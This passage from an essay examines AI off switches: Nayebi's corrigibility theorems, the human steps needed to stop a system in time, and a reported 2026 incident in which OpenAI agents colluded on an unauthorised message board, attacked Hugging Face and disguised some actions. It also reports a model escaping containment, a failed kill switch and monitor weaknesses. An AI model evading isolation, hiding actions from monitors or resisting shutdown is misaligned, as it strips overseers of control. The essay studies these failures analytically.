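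In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi takes almost the opposite approach, fixing a set of values and proving theorems about what follows from them. The paper starts with a negative result about environments in which a system can turn itself off for a reward of 0, tamper with itself so that all its later rewards are very high, and cause catastrophes that still earn a small positive reward. No single reward function whose total the system maximises can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements across such environments. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described would not tamper with itself, but would still prefer a catastrophe worth more than 0 to being off.

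Nayebi therefore gives the system five separate scores, in order of weight:

- waiting for a person's approval before it acts;
- keeping the off switch in working order;
- telling the truth;
- avoiding effects that close off later options;
- doing its task.

The weights must be far enough apart that the lower scores combined can never outweigh the first. Suppose waiting earns +1 and acting without approval earns −1, with a weight of 73, which gives waiting an advantage of 146. Truthfulness, with a weight of 42 and a range from −1 to +1, can make a difference of 84. Caution, with a weight of 41 and a range from −1 to 0, can add 41, and a task worth between −10 and 10 can add 20. Together they come to 145, so the system waits. The task score must have a limit, because a large enough task score would outweigh all the others.

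The theorem for a single decision guarantees that the system waits, whatever each side knows and even if the person sometimes errs. The Off-Switch Game could not guarantee this. Learned scores will contain errors, and Nayebi shows that the chance of failure is at most a constant times the size of the errors. But for the single decision, the error has to be small in *every* possible history. A system that learned its scores from examples may be accurate on familiar cases and badly wrong on new ones, and a seed AI will meet many new cases. Larger weights don't solve this by themselves, because multiplying all the weights by ten also multiplies the errors by ten.

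Nayebi extends the guarantee to systems that act over many steps and create other systems, which Soares and colleagues could not do. The guarantee again limits the chance of a violation but does not reduce it to zero. A limit of one in a thousand per rewrite would be no better than the 0.999 reliability that left the switch a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, so the limit would have to be very small. The claim that people benefit overall also depends on an overseer who switches the system off whenever it can be expected to do more harm than good.

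Nayebi's design writes the five values into the system and penalises it for changing them or getting people to change them. A seed AI built this way could improve its planning, memory and learning, but not its values. That restriction seems reasonable, but it depends on the definitions being right. Nayebi counts the switch as working if an order to stop leads to a state in which the agent is off. If the designers' definition of "off" leaves out the traffic program, the system will keep that definition when it rewrites itself, and the switch still won't stop it.

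The guarantee ends if somebody hacks the system and alters its values. Nayebi proves, again from Turing's result, that no procedure can decide for every altered system whether it will ever disobey. However, an auditor can certify in a practical amount of computing time that a system is safe for a limited number of steps. Operators could then make the system stop after that number of steps unless it had passed a new audit.

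## Whether people could use the switch in time

Suppose the switch works on every version of the system, and the system never interferes with it. Somebody still has to use it before the harm happens. The earlier estimate of what a switch is worth assumed a 50% chance that people would notice a serious error and stop the system in time. That chance depends on five things:

1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
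2. They recognise it as a reason to stop the system.
3. They have the authority to stop it, or can quickly reach someone who does.
4. Whoever decides is willing to bear the cost.
5. The order reaches every running copy.

If each of these five things has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If one of them has only a 10% chance, the chance of all five can't be more than 10%, however likely the others are.

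### Speed, spread and dependence

Even with a working off switch, operators may not be able to stop a seed AI in time if it improves faster than they can respond. Suppose they take a week to react, and each round of improvement increases the system's ability by 10%. If a round takes a day, the system's ability roughly doubles in that week. If a round takes an hour, the same formula gives a factor of about nine million, which mainly shows that the gains would have to shrink at some point. If they shrink quickly enough for the system to level off, the week's delay matters much less.

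Good forecasting can make up for slow reactions, as when astronomers spot an asteroid years before it would hit. But if people can't see a system's abilities growing, even slow growth can take them by surprise.

A system that runs in many places is harder to stop because the shutdown order has to reach all of them. A computer virus can survive a clean-up that misses a few machines, because those machines reinfect the rest. Ordinary software companies also run their services in several places so that a power failure in one building doesn't interrupt them. Suppose a system has 1,000 copies and its operators have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They will miss ten copies on average, and their chance of finding all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

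Dependence makes people less willing to stop a system, even when they can. In the AI's first month at the parcel depot, staff could switch it off and plan the routes themselves. Five years later, nobody remembers how to plan them, and a hospital relies on the morning delivery, so the hospital would have a good reason to oppose a shutdown. A government may rescue a badly run bank for a similar reason, because its collapse would hurt innocent depositors and borrowers. People who regard an AI system as a friend may also oppose shutting it down, even if no deliveries depend on it.

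The regular stops that Tyler recommended for inspection would help with this, because they would also give the depot's staff practice in working without the AI.

People usually come to depend on a system gradually, so one that improves slowly gives them more time to react but also more time to become dependent on it.

### One fast project or many slower ones

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of their blog posts from late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about whether one AI project could improve so quickly that it left all the others behind. Their answers affect how much time people would have to use an off switch, and how many switches they would need, though they weren't arguing about off switches.

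Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team had not become radically more productive by the time it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

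Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few great insights. These improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks between competitors, so rivals can copy the leader and stay close.

Yudkowsky expected a different result mainly because of recursion, meaning how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not because of recursion and the advantage that builds up as a system keeps optimising itself. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart did with fellow scientists. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build up more of an advantage than human teams with tools.

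The faster AI improves, the more a given lead matters. A project three months ahead of its nearest rival is about 19% more capable if ability doubles every year, and about 8,000 times more capable if it doubles every week.

In the fast case, people might need only one switch, but they would have to use it within days. In the slow case, they would have months, but if they stopped only the leader, its rival would reach the same point just three months later, so they would need every serious competitor to stop. With eight competitors, each 90% likely to stop, the chance that all of them stop is 43%. Leaks help outsiders see what a company is doing, but they also help its rivals build the same thing.

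So far, the growth of AI looks more like Hanson's picture. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the acceleration the company saw in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. But he thinks AI may help find better ways to train models as early as 2027, and that development could then outpace the techniques for overseeing the models. That would be closer to what Yudkowsky feared.

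### Nine days in July

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. The agents ran on language models that OpenAI had trained and were not seed AIs. Staff stopped them by cutting off their work from outside. The case is evidence about how quickly people notice a problem and whether they will act on it, but not about whether a system that had rewritten itself would obey an order to stop.

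METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in an earlier run of the same test. On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
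| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. Staff take the compromised service offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and stops the active tests. |
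| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. |
| 29 July | Staff find another saved version from the same family running and shut it down. |

OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. METR found that activity wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but it doesn't know why so many ended then.

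The delay occurred even though some OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs. Around 26 May, one of the company's internal teams saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

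Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, but it couldn't switch off another company's agents and didn't know whose they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

The advice of 27 June is easier to criticise in hindsight than it was at the time, because staff who watch many automated systems receive many false alarms. Suppose that 10 runs out of 100,000 are dangerous, and that a monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The staff then get about 1,009 alarms, of which 9 are real, so someone who dismisses every alarm will be right more than 99% of the time.

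OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure about an alert. It aims to notify the people on call for the most serious alerts within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The protocol will state who has the authority to pause or end a run, and OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. Pausing when unsure is a sensible response to the false-alarm problem, although it will stop a lot of harmless work if the monitor is poor.

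The company also expanded its monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says that the earlier system did not cover every training run or other task in which a model used tools. OpenAI says that its newer monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI was assessing its own remedy and already knew what to look for. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the attack or whether the company's planned fixes would work.

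People can't read everything that so many agents write. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. Even weeks after the attack, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised at least one of its actions, though only on a small scale.

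### From the decision to the halt

OpenAI's next serious incident came on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work on its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had probed government websites, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself linked it to the 20 September incident.

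OpenAI seems to have been better at detecting the problem this time than in July, but may have been worse at stopping the model. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says a monitor caught the incident, while TechSpot reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI worked on its shutdown systems before resuming training, which is consistent with TechSpot's report.

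The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it restarted training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The company announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes moving that work into offline environments.

By November the company had also introduced a central stopping system called Control Room. The Insider explains that each research task has its own identifier, and the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before the model can produce an answer. If someone has stopped the task, Control Room blocks the request. The model can take up to 35 seconds to stop after someone stops the task, because the software briefly stores permissions. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it recovers. In November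 this last safeguard covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research.

With this design, the operators don't have to find every copy. If 1,200 agents all need the same permission, withdrawing it stops all of them. The design might therefore have shortened the nine days between 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, and 29 July, when it shut down the leftover version, but not the nine days before that, because nobody had decided to stop anything in response to the attack.

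Control Room also can't stop a copy that runs on software that doesn't ask for permission. OpenAI says it continually checks for models running outside the system. A seed AI that could redesign the software it ran on would be a harder problem, because it might remove the request for permission.

Monitoring still has weaknesses. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described several that they had found in a review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

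An AI monitor can order a stop through Control Room. This saves time, and may be the only practical way to watch thousands of agents at once. In an August post on its safeguards, OpenAI said it expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. But the switch would then depend partly on the monitor's judgement. If developers build the monitor and the system it watches in similar ways, both may have the same blind spot.

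### Whether companies will pay for a stop

Tyler expected people to be reluctant to stop such useful machines. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence that a company will accept the losses from stopping. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, after the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* says the company's stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research. The September pause lasted another 11 days.

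OpenAI also postponed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria.

These decisions are only a weak test of Tyler's prediction, because few people outside the company relied on what it stopped. The main model in the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, remained commercially available. OpenAI had a reason to treat them differently, since the version that customers used had safeguards that the test version lacked. But it did not have to decide whether to stop a dangerous system that its customers needed. Postponing the release was a bigger sacrifice, but customers did not yet depend on that model because they had never had it.

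A simple rule would be to stop a system when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the loss that stopping would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping. Suppose *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 5. It is then worth stopping whenever *p* is above 0.5%. But if only 100 of the 1,000 would fall on the company, the company saves money by stopping only when *p* is above 5%. For any alarm between those figures, the company would do better to keep the system running and everyone else would do better if it stopped. Growing dependence on the system makes the problem worse by raising *C*.

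Governments can narrow that gap by making companies pay for harm to others. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing of AI models. According to Inc. Russia, he cites at least 80 incidents and is asking the court to make the company change its procedures. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says that all large AI developers face similar risks. The lawsuit came four months after a three-day attack, too late to stop it, but the prospect of being sued may make a company stop sooner next time.

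Competition also gives developers a reason not to stop. Tyler thought that less careful projects would probably finish before one that took the trouble to get a superintelligent machine's goals right. A company that pauses alone has the same worry. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree not to go beyond a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Each company would then have less reason to fear falling behind if it stopped.

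No such agreement existed when Exame reported the proposal, and the developers would first have to agree on what to measure. One measure Pachocki suggests is how well a model predicts the next piece of text in a fixed sample. But companies train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing its score from the initial stage.

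Two days after the proposal, Exame reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had described some unreleased models as more capable and harder to control. They were discussing whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones. Anthropic had delayed one stage of training to improve its security. Neither company had announced a general halt, and OpenAI had released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the week before.
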